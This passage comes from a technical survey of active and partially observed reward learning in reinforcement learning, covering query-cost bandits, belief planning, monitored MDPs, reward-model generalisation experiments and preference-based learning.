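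Thompson sampling draws one possible set of rewards from the agent's beliefs and acts optimally as if those rewards were the true ones. Under that assumption a query would cost c and reveal nothing, so the agent never queries. It makes a new draw at each step and may pull a different arm, but its beliefs about the rewards never improve.

Q-learning fails because it estimates the value of actions in each state but not the value of the knowledge gained by querying. Querying does not change which state comes next, so the true Q-value of an action with a query is exactly c below its Q-value without one. As the estimates become more accurate, the agent more firmly prefers not to query. Random exploration produces some queries, but they are as likely to fall on the last step as on the first, and on a useless reward as on a useful one. For example, an agent that picks a random pair of action and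 query choice on 10% of steps makes such queries on about 5% of all steps.

An agent that pulls an arm it believes to be worse should always query the reward, since otherwise it gives up reward without learning anything. Krueger and colleagues add that scoring each arm separately and picking the highest score cannot work, because the choice between two arms can depend on the value of a third.

### What a query is worth

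An optimal agent queries when the information is worth more than c. Krueger and colleagues estimate the value of knowing a reward by comparing two agents in the environments that the agent considers possible:

VOI = E[V(informed policy) − V(ignorant policy)]

Here V is the expected return. The informed policy is the best one given the reward in question, and the ignorant policy is the best one without it.

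Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.6, and arm B always gives the same reward, which is equally likely to be 1 or 0. An agent that doesn't know B's reward pulls A and earns 0.6 per step. An agent that knows it pulls B if the reward is 1 and A otherwise, and earns 0.8 per step on average, so the knowledge is worth 0.2 on each later step. To learn B's reward, the agent must incur a query cost c and pull B once, which earns 0.1 less on average than pulling A. If c = 0.5, the total expected cost is 0.6, and the query is worthwhile if at least four steps remain after it, since the expected gain is then at least 0.8.

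One query settles the matter in this example, but when rewards are noisy, a single query often changes nothing. Suppose A gives an average reward of 0.7, and B gives 1 with a probability that is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2, and otherwise 0. If the agent queries B once and sees a 1, the chance that B is the better version rises to 80%, and its expected reward rises to 0.68. That is still below 0.7, so the agent would keep pulling A whatever the query showed, and the query alone has no value. After two 1s in a row, however, B's expected reward is about 0.76. This happens 34% of the time, and with 1,000 steps to go, being able to switch to B adds about 22 to the expected total reward. At c = 1 the two queries cost at most 2.4, including the reward lost by pulling B. An agent that looks only one query ahead would never make the first one. Krueger and colleagues conclude that a good rule has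 to estimate the effect of several queries in a row, as their heuristic MCCH does.

In problems with several states, some rewards are not worth observing, however low the query cost. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so a reward for being there would add the same amount to every policy's return and could not change which policy is best. Schulze and Evans illustrate this with two small problems. In Late Fork, the agent has no choices until the last state, where it can take either of two actions, so it should query only the rewards for those two. In Early Fork, the agent chooses between two separate paths at the start. Every reward along both paths matters, because the agent has to compare their totals.

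To skip the useless queries, the agent must know which states it cannot avoid. It can learn this without querying any rewards, so the best plan is sometimes to explore first and query rewards once it knows how the states connect.

### Query first, then stop for good

In a bandit, the optimal agent makes all its queries at the start. If it does not query on some step, it has the same information on the next step and one fewer step in which to use it. A query cannot have become more valuable, so if querying was not worthwhile before, it is still not worthwhile.

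Efroni and colleagues prove a version of this for any policy, optimal or not. For every policy that makes at most B queries, another policy queries on the first B steps and has the same expected regret. This holds because the agent learns nothing from an unqueried step, so it can postpone that step until after the queries without losing any information the original policy used.

The result depends on a fixed reward distribution, a known horizon, and a single situation. If the rewards drift, old observations go out of date and the agent has to query again. If the run is longer than expected, queries that were not worthwhile may become so. Tucker and colleagues handle an unknown horizon by guessing its length and doubling the guess each time the run exceeds it, while keeping the old data.

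The last condition fails most often. An unqueried step can still take the agent to a new state where a query is worth making, as at the end of Late Fork. The same happens when the agent's actions don't determine which situation comes next. Efroni and colleagues give an example with two situations and a budget that grows by one query on a random half of the steps. An adversary presents situation 1 whenever the budget grows and situation 2 otherwise. An agent that queries as soon as its budget allows learns only about situation 1, and its regret is at least a quarter of the number of steps.

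Their remedy is to query only when the uncertainty about the chosen action is large compared with the budget. In a bandit, this means querying an arm only if it has had fewer than about B/K queries, where B is the total budget released so far, which reserves a share of the budget for every arm. In the example with two situations, the regret of their method grows only as √n.

### Planning over beliefs

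A more principled method models the problem as a Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which a state combines the agent's position in the environment with its current beliefs about how the environment works. A query that reveals a reward updates the agent's beliefs about the rewards, while ⊥ leaves them unchanged. Schulze and Evans show that this turns an ARL problem into an ordinary planning problem in which everything is known, including how evidence changes the agent's beliefs.

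In the example with noisy rewards, the belief after two 1s is a separate state, with a higher value than the starting belief because the agent can now switch to B. A planner that looks far enough ahead takes this value into account and makes the first query because it may lead to that state. It needs no exploration bonus because the state values already include the value of information.

Exact planning is limited to tiny problems because the number of possible beliefs grows so quickly. When every reward is 0 or 1, the agent's belief about an arm depends on how many 0s and 1s it has seen from that arm, so K arms and n steps give on the order of n^(2K) belief states. With two arms and 10,000 steps, that is about 10^16. Schulze and Evans therefore use a tree search called BAMCP++ to approximate exact planning.

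### Rules with guarantees

Tucker and colleagues replace beliefs with confidence bounds, which limit how far an observed average can plausibly be from the true one. Their Worth-it-Width algorithm keeps querying until one arm is clearly best, or until the largest gap the data allow is so small that choosing the wrong arm would lose less than further querying. The threshold for this gap is of order (c/n)^(1/3), the worst gap from the first table, times a logarithmic factor. Unlike Fixed-N, which makes the same number of queries whatever the gap, Worth-it-Width can stop early when the gap is large.

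Neither rule takes account of the situation the agent is in. For this Tucker and colleagues propose a heuristic that compares c with the expected benefit of the label at hand. If Φ is an upper bound on the loss per step, the agent queries when

(n − t) · [Φ(without the label) − Φ(with the label)] > c

This method looks only one query ahead, but it avoids the trap described above because the bound Φ shrinks with each informative label even if the agent's preferred arm stays the same. Φ is an upper bound on the possible loss, not an estimate of the expected loss, so the agent may buy labels that a Bayesian planner would skip.

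Tucker and colleagues tested the heuristic on a dataset of articles that Yahoo showed at random on its front page, with 20 articles to choose from at each step and query costs of 0.01 and 0.1. Over 1,000 steps, it earned about as much as a linear model that was fitted to all the data and had no query costs. Fixed-N did worse because it requested more labels than it needed. This supports deciding whether to request a label based on the situation, although they prove no regret bound for the heuristic.

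### How many labels are enough in larger problems

In problems with many states, learning the transitions takes so much experience that the agent can often do without seeing most of the rewards. Efroni and colleagues study episodes of H steps in which the agent may choose which rewards to see. They prove that one query per episode, or 1% of the rewards when H is 100, is enough for regret to grow at the best possible rate for an agent that sees all H rewards, up to logarithmic factors.

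If most rewards are zero, the agent needs even fewer queries. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and L non-zero rewards, one query every SAH/L episodes is enough. For 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and 8 non-zero rewards, this is one query per 100 episodes, or one per 1,000 steps. The agent must know an upper limit on the number of non-zero rewards, but not where they are.

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, go further and let the agent explore without seeing any rewards. For each state and step of the episode, their algorithm assigns a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and uses an ordinary learning method to find policies that get there. It then runs policies chosen at random from these and records the trajectories. States that no policy can reach with more than a tiny probability are left out, since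 they hardly affect any policy's return. These data are enough to compute a policy within ε of the best for any reward function supplied afterwards.

Exploring without seeing rewards takes at most order H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithms and smaller terms, and no algorithm can do it in fewer than order S²AH²/ε². When the reward is known from the start, order SAH²/ε² is enough, so exploring without it takes about S times as many episodes. With S = 20 states, A = 4 actions, H = 10 steps per episode and ε = 1 (a tenth of the maximum return), the lower bound is around 160,000 episodes, or 1.6 million steps. If rewards don't vary at random, labelling each combination of state, action and step once takes only 800 labels. Jin and colleagues remark that learning the reward is usually not the hard part, because an agent that has explored well enough to plan has also visited every important state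 and action often enough to learn their rewards. But the agent ignores reward throughout this exploration, and in ARL the lost reward counts as regret.

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, add a method for choosing what to label. The agent explores without rewards, then selects a small set of the state-action pairs it has visited. It builds this set by repeatedly picking the pair on which the reward functions that remain plausible disagree most. A person then labels each pair as good or bad. The selection does not depend on the answers, so the person can label the whole set in one batch.

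The person may make mistakes but must answer correctly with probability greater than ½ + Δ, where Δ is now a margin, not a gap between arms. Someone who is right at least 80% of the time has a margin of 0.3. The number of labels is then at most of order H·dim²/Δ², up to logarithms, where dim measures the complexity of the possible reward functions and is about d for functions linear in d features. With 10 steps, 5 features and a margin of 0.3, this is about 2,800 labels before constants and logarithms.

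This number of labels does not depend on how complicated the transitions are or how close to optimal the policy must be. Once the estimate of the person's answers is accurate to within Δ, rounding it to good or bad gives exactly the right reward, so further labels add nothing. The amount of exploration still grows as 1/ε², so a policy ten times closer to optimal takes about 100 times as much experience but no more labels. The n^(2/3) rate for bandits does not apply because it comes from rewards that differ only slightly, which cannot happen when every reward is either good or bad.

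In a small simulated problem, Kong and Yang needed about 70 chosen labels to get within 0.02 of the best policy, compared with about 200 chosen at random. Getting within 0.01 at a margin of 0.05 took about 150 labels and 2,000 steps of experience, an observation rate of 7.5%. The guarantee also requires the true pattern of answers to belong to the family of functions the learner considers, which is hard to check when a person is judging something as loosely defined as a good conversation. If every state-action pair has its own unrelated reward, dim is about the number of pairs, and the bound is no better than labelling them all.

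## Experiments in small simulated problems

The rates in the last two sections leave out constants and describe worst cases, so they are a poor guide to how much a given method loses on a given task. Experimenters can measure that loss in small simulated problems. If a problem has a few dozen states and the experimenter wrote its rules, a computer can calculate the best policy and its return exactly, and the loss is the difference between that return and the learner's. Small problems are also quick to repeat. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, the source of the corridor example, averaged their results over 100 random seeds, and a single run took between 3 and 45 minutes on one processor core.

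The exact benchmark is the best policy for an agent that already knows the rewards. A learner must incur query costs to discover them, so even a perfect learner falls short of this benchmark. Comparing with the best possible learner would be fairer, but it usually takes too much computation. Schulze and Evans therefore also compare their agents with the best policy's return minus the cost of a few queries.

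Most of these experiments also use a table with a separate value for each state, so nothing the agent learns about one state carries over to another. They can't show whether a neural network would correctly predict rewards the agent hasn't observed, which is very important in large problems. Only the last experiment in this section tests that.

### When to stop paying

The mind-changing cost heuristic (MCCH) of Krueger and colleagues is a stopping rule for bandits with a query cost. It compares the cost of changing the agent's mind with the loss the agent risks by making up its mind now. The agent queries only if

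c · m < α · R

Here R is the regret the agent expects, given its current beliefs, if it commits to the arm that looks best for all the remaining steps. The constant α sets how eager the agent is to query, and m is a rough estimate of how many queries in a row it would take for the second-best arm to catch up with the best:

m = 2 · ((T + 1) · Δ)², rounded up, and at least 1

T is the number of times the agent has observed an arm, and Δ is the gap between that arm's average and the best one. With several arms, the agent uses the one with the smallest result. The square makes sense because new rewards must be off by about TΔ in total to move an average of T rewards by Δ, and chance errors add up only as the square root of their number.

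Suppose c = 2, α = 1, 5,000 steps remain and the gap is 0.2. After 9 observations of the weaker arm, m is 8 and the queries needed to change the agent's choice would cost 16, so it queries if it expects committing to lose more than about 0.003 per step. After 49 observations, m is 200 and the cost is 400, so the expected loss has to exceed 0.08 per step. By then the agent is fairly sure which arm is better, so under the rule it commits to that arm and never queries again. Until it commits, an ordinary bandit algorithm chooses which arm to pull.

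Krueger and colleagues compared MCCH with three other rules over 10,000 steps, at query costs of 2 and 50. One rule estimates the value of making several queries in a row, one queries on step t with probability 1/t, and one stops querying when its bandit algorithm has only one arm left in contention. MCCH never quite beat the others, but it was more robust across the two costs. The last two rules don't depend on the cost, so they sometimes did badly. Querying with probability 1/t, for example, makes about ten queries in 10,000 steps at either cost.

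On a six-armed bandit, MCCH also had slightly lower regret than a rule that stopped querying at a preset time. More usefully, its regret was much less sensitive to α than the other rule's was to its stopping time. The right stopping time depends on the gaps between the arms, which the agent doesn't know in advance.

### Which states are worth a query

In their next experiments, Krueger and colleagues used problems with several states, in which the agent knows how the states connect but not the rewards. One is a chain of length 10 with a reward only at the end. Another, the long-Y, has the same length, but its path splits only at the end, so the agent should query only the last two states. The agent had 4,096 episodes, and the query cost was 1 or 10.

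The agent chose its actions by Thompson sampling, and a separate rule determined the queries. One group of rules simulated the rest of the run for several values of N and chose the best one, where N is the number of times to query each state-action pair. The other group set N separately for each pair, from the value of information (VOI) per episode:

N = k · E · VOI / c

E is the number of episodes left and k is a constant set to 1. If knowing a reward is worth 0.01 per episode, the agent queries it 41 times at c = 1 and 4 times at c = 10. N is zero for a state the agent can't avoid.

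The VOI rules did better on the long-Y, as expected, because they don't waste queries on the stem. The simulation rules did better on the chain. The VOI rules earned more reward there, but their extra spending on queries outweighed the gain, and a smaller k might have helped. They also made too few of their queries early in the run, when information is worth most. Each estimate used a single environment drawn from the agent's beliefs, and in many such draws, learning a reward appears to have no value even when it does.

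On the chain at the high query cost, an agent that never queried did remarkably well. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task and to the agent's somewhat optimistic initial beliefs about the rewards. The total cost of querying probably mattered too. If the chain has two actions in each of its ten states, querying every state-action pair 25 times, as one of their baselines could, costs 5,000 at c = 10. That is about 1.2 per episode, which is more than a reward of 1 at the end of the chain. Never querying has no query cost and needs no tuning, so it is a sensible control for any method that pays to observe rewards. Krueger and colleagues caution that their experiments were not a rigorous evaluation of the methods.

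### Planning with simulated queries

Schulze and Evans tried to avoid such rules by planning over beliefs. They started from BAMCP, an algorithm that approximates this kind of planning by simulation. Before each real step, BAMCP draws a possible environment from the agent's beliefs and simulates the rest of the run in it, repeating this many thousands of times. Each simulation first follows a search tree, whose branches are sequences of actions and observations. At each branching point, it takes the action with the highest total of average return so far and a bonus for rarely tried actions. Beyond the tree, a simpler "rollout" policy chooses the remaining actions. To handle paid rewards, Schulze and Evans gave each action two versions, with and without a query.

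With unlimited simulations, BAMCP finds the best way to learn, but in practice it hardly ever queries. Its rollout policy is a Q-learner trained on the rewards the agent has actually observed, and before the first query there are none. A simulated query therefore costs c, but the rollout that follows doesn't use what it revealed. Even if an arm has produced a reward on all ten simulated pulls, the rollout is equally likely to pull the other arm. Simulated queries then appear to have a cost and no benefit, so the agent doesn't make real ones, and the Q-learner never gets any data.

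The improved version, BAMCP++, avoids this circularity by letting the rollout policy learn during the simulation. Each simulation starts with a fresh copy of the Q-learner and trains it on the simulated queries. If a simulated query reveals a good arm, the rollout then tends to pull that arm, so the return reflects the query's value. BAMCP++ also runs several rollouts from each new branching point before it compares the actions there, because one unlucky rollout can make the search abandon a query that was worth making.

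Schulze and Evans tested both algorithms on a two-armed bandit whose arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, at c = 0.5. Over 30 steps, always pulling the better arm earns 24 on average, or 22.5 after subtracting c for each of three queries, and pulling at random earns 15. In most runs longer than 15 steps, BAMCP++ came close to the best policy's return minus the cost of three queries, while BAMCP was closer to random. BAMCP almost never queried over 30 steps and did so only with low probability over 50, although the ideal learner queries on each of the first few steps.

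BAMCP++ had trouble with shorter runs. With 12 steps, a query is still worthwhile, but only if the agent plays flawlessly afterwards. Most simulated runs that begin with a query contain a mistake and end badly, so the search needs a great many of them to find that querying is worthwhile. With 15 steps, 100,000 simulations were still too few for this. Schulze and Evans found the same weakness when they ran BAMCP on an ordinary reinforcement learning task, in which the agent sees all rewards but has to repeat a long loop many times to profit from exploring it. BAMCP did well with loops of four steps, but its performance fell quickly as the loops grew, until it was no better than a simple Q-learner.

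### Simple rules on longer tasks

Schulze and Evans then compared BAMCP++ with two Q-learners that use fixed rules for querying. First-N queries each state-action pair on its first N visits. The other uses a version of MCCH for problems with several states. It queries while cμ is less than the number of episodes left times the gap between the best return still possible and the return of the best known policy. The tuned constant μ replaces the estimate m, which is hard to compute here.

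The experiments used 25 random problems with five states and three actions each, plus the Late Fork and Early Fork problems from the previous section. The table shows average total return after query costs, with c = 0.5. The number after each fork is its length, and the best possible return is one per episode.

| Task | BAMCP++ | First-N | MCCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random problems | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
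| Late Fork 4, 30 episodes | 28.2 | 26.1 | 25.1 |
| Late Fork 4, 50 episodes | 45.2 | 46.3 | 41.7 |
| Early Fork 5, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Early Fork 5, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

BAMCP++ performed best on the random problems without querying more than First-N, so it seems to have chosen its queries better. It had an advantage, since its prior was the distribution from which Schulze and Evans drew the problems. MCCH performed worst, even though they tuned it separately for each type of task after it queried far too much with a single setting.

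On the forks, BAMCP++ had the highest score in all four tasks with 30 episodes, and First-N had the highest in all four with 50. Early Fork 5 with 50 episodes is 250 steps long, and BAMCP++ had to search its much larger tree with the same 200,000 simulations per step as on the shorter tasks. First-N does better in longer runs relative to the best possible return because the cost of its unnecessary queries is fixed. In Late Fork 4, querying each action once includes four unavoidable actions as well as the two at the fork. At c = 0.5, querying the unavoidable actions costs 2, which is 7% of the best possible return over 30 episodes and 4% over 50.

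The tasks also suited First-N. All the rewards were 0 or 1 and the gaps in value between actions were rarely small, so one value of N worked for every action in every problem. Schulze and Evans point out that if some rewards were far noisier than others, the agent would need to query those many more times, and a single N would fit badly. Their results suggest that careful planning helps when a run is short and the query cost is high relative to the rewards at stake, but that a crude rule catches up when the run is long enough to make up for its query costs.

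### Monitored problems and the corridor

In a monitored MDP, the agent sees the states of both the environment and the monitor at each step, and chooses an action for each. The monitor has its own rewards, which are usually costs. Its next state can depend on the states and actions of both processes, and the monitor's current state and action determine whether the agent sees the environment's reward or ⊥. The agent tries to maximise

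Return = Σ γᵗ (environment reward + monitor reward)

whether or not it sees the environment reward. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which the monitor has one state and an "ask" action with a reward of −c. Random hiding is the case in which the monitor has no actions at all.

In the corridor, the button turns the monitor on and off. Suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step on which the monitor is on. As before, the small coin on the left is worth 1, the large coin on the right is worth 10, and γ is 0.9. An optimistic agent starts with a high estimate for both coins, say 20. The small coin is one step away, so it looks worth 20, while the large one is four steps away and looks worth 20 × 0.9³, or 14.6, so the agent goes left.

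With monitoring off, the agent sees ⊥ instead of the reward, so its estimate for the small coin stays at 20. If it could see the reward, the estimate would drop to 1 and it would go right in the next episode. Instead, it takes the small coin in every episode and earns 1 each time, when it could earn 7.3. It doesn't push the button because its optimistic estimates account for the cost of monitoring but not the benefit. Monitoring one trip to each coin would take five steps and cost 5, not counting the walk to the button, and the agent would then earn 6.3 more in every later episode.

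A reward model that fills in the missing rewards doesn't solve the problem, because it has to learn from observed rewards and this agent never observes the reward for a coin.

### Going where the agent has been least

The agent of Parisi and colleagues decides whether to explore without using its reward estimates. It counts how often it has tried each pair of state and action, where both include the monitor's part. If log t divided by the lowest count is above a threshold, where t is the number of steps so far, the agent heads for the pair with that count. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value. In the corridor, standing at the large coin with monitoring on is one of these pairs, so the agent eventually tries it and sees the reward of 10.

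The agent navigates with a variant of the successor representation, which predicts how often a policy will visit each state, with later visits discounted. For every possible goal, the agent learns a table of these predictions by Q-learning, with an artificial reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, a goal k steps away has a value of at least 0.9ᵏ in a deterministic problem, so moving towards higher values brings the agent closer to the goal. The agent always sees the artificial reward, so it can learn from every step, even where the monitor hides all of the environment's rewards.

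Parisi and colleagues prove that this agent converges to the best policy under three conditions. The agent must be able to reach any state-action pair from any other, each environment reward must be observable in at least one situation, and the monitor must be truthful. The proof shows that the share of time spent exploring goes to zero, though this can take a long time. With 360 state-action pairs, at most 20 expected steps to any goal and their threshold of 0.01, the bound on this share is above 100% at a million steps, and so uninformative, and about 1.5% at a billion.

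They tested the method on eight small tasks, most of them grids in which a large coin is worth 1 and a nearer, small coin is worth 0.1. Some contain quicksand or toxic clouds, and in one, River Swim, a current often pushes the agent back from the large reward. They ran each task with full visibility and with each of five monitors. The last column shows how much longer the agents trained than they did with full visibility.

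| Monitor | When the agent sees the reward | Cost | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Half the time for non-zero rewards, always for zeros | None | ×1 |
| Ask | When it asks | 0.2 per request | ×3 |
| Button | While monitoring is on | 0.2 per step, and 2 for ending an episode with it on | ×2 |
| Random experts | When it picks the one expert in four who is available | 0.2 | ×10 |
| Level up | After a correct sequence of monitor actions | 0.2 per action | ×20 |

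The five rival methods explored through optimism, random actions or various novelty bonuses, and all used a reward model to estimate missing rewards. When every reward was visible and nothing was random, pure optimism worked best. With the monitors, only the new method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs, although its lead on River Swim was not significant.

Even the random monitor misled the competing methods, although seeing a reward there costs nothing and requires no special action. The reward model starts with random guesses, which shape the Q-values that determine where the agent goes next, so a bad early guess can keep the agent away from the rewards that would correct it. In one River Swim run with the button, the new method tried every pair between 374 and 3,425 times in 40,000 steps, while some competing methods never tried certain pairs with monitoring on.

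These results measure the policy the agent has learned and exclude the penalties for requesting rewards during training. On an empty six-by-six grid with the ask monitor, the agent trained for 15,000 steps and saw about 7,500 rewards, because half of all the pairs include a request. At 0.2 per request, the penalties totaled about 1,500. The best policy takes 11 steps to collect the large coin, so over the same 15,000 steps it would have earned about 1,360, less than the agent lost in penalties.

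It also could not have stopped exploring. At 15,000 steps, the rule would allow it to exploit only if it had tried each of the 360 pairs about 960 times, which takes at least 346,000 steps. Constant exploration is acceptable if training is a separate phase and only the final policy matters, but it would be a very poor result under the definition of regret used for paid rewards.

### Rewards that nobody can see

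The least-visited rule explores all pairs evenly, including those about which the agent has nothing left to learn. The algorithm in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* keeps separate estimates of the environment's rewards, the monitor's rewards and the transitions. It adds a bonus to each that shrinks as data accumulate, so the agent explores where its estimates are still uncertain. The algorithm also assumes the worst about rewards it has never seen, which creates a new difficulty because the agent then has no reason to visit the places where it might see them.

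The algorithm therefore alternates between "optimize" and "observe" episodes. In optimize episodes, it follows the best policy under its estimates, with the pessimistic assumption. In observe episodes, it ignores the task and tries to see rewards it has never seen. Its incentive to try a pair is an upper estimate of the chance that the reward will show. After n failed attempts this estimate is 1 − e^(−β/n), where β is a constant. With β = 3, it is 26% after ten attempts and 3% after a hundred, so the agent gradually stops trying pairs whose reward never appears. In practice the number of observe episodes grows with the logarithm of the total, which would be about seven in the first thousand episodes if the logarithm is natural.

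The main test was a grid called Bottleneck, with a treasure worth 1, gold bars worth 0.1, a snake worth −10, and some cells with a reward of −10 that the agent can never see. In the other cells, the agent sees the reward only while a button-operated monitor is on. The new algorithm learned to reach the treasure and avoid the hidden cells. The least-visited method kept entering them because its reward model's initial estimates, chosen at random between −0.1 and 0.1, were never corrected. Pessimistic initial values would eventually fix this.

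When the monitor showed a reward only 5% of the time even while on, the new algorithm still found the best cautious policy, but much more slowly. It took about 30% fewer steps when it was given a model of the monitor in advance. It also did better than the least-visited method on 43 of the 48 combinations of task and monitor from the earlier paper, and about equally well on the other five. The researchers tuned its constants by hand for each environment, which gave it an advantage.

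Bottleneck is a favourable test of pessimism, because the hidden cells really are as bad as the agent assumes.

### Carrying rewards over to unmonitored states

Mohammedalamen and Bowling replaced the tables with neural networks. Their plant-watering robot moves around a ten-by-ten grid with eight plants in random places, which makes more than 10¹⁸ possible states. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for overwatering and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. One network, trained only on visible rewards, predicts the reward from the state and action. A second network estimates the Q-values using the predicted rewards.

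In the first experiment, the robot lost 0.2 each time it asked to see a reward. The robot with the reward model soon learned to water the plants without asking. A robot that recorded hidden rewards as zero kept asking on every step, and one that skipped hidden rewards asked only when it watered. This is the reverse of what one would expect from the update rules. Recording hidden rewards as zero should make asking look worthwhile only when there is a reward to see, so the two labels may have been swapped. Either way, both robots kept asking to see rewards they could already have predicted. The plants start fully dry and need two waterings each, and about five more become necessary in a 100-step episode, so the robot can earn at most about 21, and asking on every step would lose it 20.

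The reward model worked for about six million steps, but then the robot's score fell and it started asking again. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suspect that the networks had lost some of their ability to learn, a known problem in long training runs.

In the second experiment, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room and couldn't ask for them in the right half. An agent that uses a table can't solve this problem, because nothing it observes shows whether watering is good on the right. A pessimistic agent would stay on the left. With the reward model, the robot watered the plants on both sides about equally well. The model had learned that watering a dry plant earns 1, and plants look the same on both sides.

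The third experiment added four cacti to the right half, where the robot never observed rewards. Watering a cactus gives a reward of −1, but the robot watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants. Three numbers in the input encoded the type of plant, with 1, 1, 0 for an ordinary plant, 0, 1, 1 for a cactus and 0, 0, 0 for bare floor. The left half had only ordinary plants and floor, and the middle number is enough to distinguish those, so training did not teach the network to treat cacti differently. The robot's predicted return would not have revealed the mistake, because the prediction came from the same model.

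As a remedy, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. They computed policies by repeatedly sampling ten models and optimising for the worst one, the average of the worst five, or the average of all ten. In this version, the robot could see the rewards for both ordinary plants and cacti on the left, and the right half also contained unfamiliar plants with other codes. The table shows how often per episode the robot watered two types of plant on the right.

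| Policy | Ordinary plants | Unfamiliar plant 1, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 4.13 | 4.01 |
| Average of ten models | 5.45 | 1.23 |
| Worst five of ten | 4.83 | 0.82 |
| Worst one of ten | 4.77 | 0.75 |

The cautious policies watered the unfamiliar plant about a fifth as often as the single model did, without neglecting the ordinary plants. Simply averaging ten models accounts for 85% of the drop. The single model's figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 8.02, so some runs watered the plant constantly and others hardly at all. The experiment shows that the robot became more careful, but not whether it earned more, because Mohammedalamen and Bowling report how often it watered the unfamiliar plants and not what it lost by doing so.

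Even the most cautious policy occasionally watered this plant. Its code is the exact opposite of the cactus's, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that this made it look like a "super-plant" to the reward model. An ensemble can identify a reward as uncertain only when its members' predictions differ, and models trained on the same visible rewards can all make the same mistake about the hidden ones.

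## Experiments with deep agents that see few rewards while they train

A deep agent's neural networks generalise across states, unlike the tables used in most of the last section's experiments. This makes each visible reward more useful, but it also spreads mistakes, as with the robot that watered cacti. The main experiments on deep agents date from 2016 to 2022 and used networks that are tiny by current standards, so the label counts below are mostly of historical interest.

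### The pendulum task of 2016

OpenAI Gym was a public collection of practice tasks for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), a post released with the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, mentioned that some of the paper's problems were already appearing in Gym. Gym had a pendulum task that withheld the reward at random. The blog page *OpenAI Pendulum-v0* lists it as SemiSupervisedPendulumRandom-v0, with 1,000 steps, 100 trials and no score at which the task counts as solved. The listing includes neither the observation rate nor any results.

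In the ordinary version of the task, the agent applies a torque to hold a pendulum upright, and its reward on each step is

r = −(θ² + 0.1·ω² + 0.001·u²)

Here θ is the angle from upright in radians, ω is the speed of rotation and u is the torque. Rewards range from about −16.3 to 0. The agent can observe or compute everything in the formula, so if it knew the formula's form, three visible rewards would usually be enough to work out the three coefficients. A neural network needs more, but the simple formula helps explain why Amodei and colleagues expected agents to succeed on such tasks.

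Zero is the score for perfect balance in this task, so recording a hidden reward as zero makes that step look perfect. This does little harm at a constant observation rate, but it could badly mislead the learner if the rate fell during training. A pendulum that hangs still earns −9.9 per step. Its recorded average would be −9.9 at p = 1 and about −1 at p = 0.1, so the agent would appear to improve while the pendulum did not move.

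### Rewards in some settings and not in others

*Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* studies an agent that sees every reward in a few "labelled" settings and none in a wider range of "unlabelled" ones. A robot's success might be measurable in the laboratory where it trains but not in the homes where it later works. The observation rate is zero in the unlabelled settings, so reweighting the visible rewards can't help there.

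The method, called S3G, first trains a policy on the true reward in the labelled settings, with a bonus for varied behaviour. It then records the policy's trials as demonstrations of the task. In the unlabelled settings, it alternates between two updates. One adjusts a reward model so that the demonstrations score well compared with the agent's current trials, and the other adjusts the policy to earn more of the predicted reward. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. S3G uses the true reward only in the first stage.

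Finn and colleagues compared S3G with three alternatives on four simulated tasks. The first, the baseline that discards unlabelled experience, trained only in the labelled settings. The second, reward regression, trained a network to predict the measured rewards and used its predictions in the unlabelled settings. The third received the true reward in every setting. The table shows success rates across a range of labelled and unlabelled settings.

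| Task and what changes in the unlabelled settings | Labelled only | Reward regression | S3G | True reward everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer around an obstacle, 0.5 high instead of 0.2 | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Reach with an arm up to 100 times as heavy | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Reach for a target seen by camera, over a wider area | 69% | below 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Jump a wall of 0.5 metres instead of 0.2 | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

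S3G beat the baseline by 14 to 23 percentage points. Reward regression did worse than the baseline on the first two tasks, probably because the network had to predict rewards in situations unlike those it had trained on.

More surprisingly, S3G beat the agent that saw the true reward everywhere on two tasks. Finn and colleagues attribute this to shaping, meaning that the learned reward gave the agent more useful guidance along the way than the true one. But S3G also trained on more samples, which may account for part of its lead. On the task with the heavy arm, it used 200 labelled and 900 unlabelled samples, while the agent with the true reward used 300. On the obstacle task, S3G used 550 samples in total and the other agent used 250.

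### Learning from comparisons of short clips

Christiano and colleagues gave their agents no reward numbers at all. The agents learned eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games from answers to a single question, which was whether one clip of the agent's behaviour was better than another. The clips lasted one to two seconds. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The agent acted in its environment, and a policy-gradient method adjusted its policy to earn more of the reward that a reward model predicted.
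2. The system chose pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and showed them to a person, who preferred one, called a tie or declined to judge.
3. The reward model trained on the answers collected so far, and its new predictions went back to the agent.

To learn from comparisons, the model needs a link between rewards and answers. If its predicted rewards add up to R₁ over the first clip and R₂ over the second, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

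P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the model predicts total rewards of 2 and 1 for two clips, it gives a 73% chance that a person will prefer the first. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit people's answers. Because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10% of answers are random, which lowers the 73% to 71%. *B-Pref* (2021), a later benchmark for learning from preferences, uses the same basic formula and warns that ignoring a teacher's systematic biases can lead to poor inferences about what the teacher wants.

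An agent that sees no reward can still pick up hints about the task. In the standard robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, which shows that falling matters. Christiano and colleagues replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. They also blacked out the Atari score, which Amodei and colleagues had thought an agent might learn to read from the screen.

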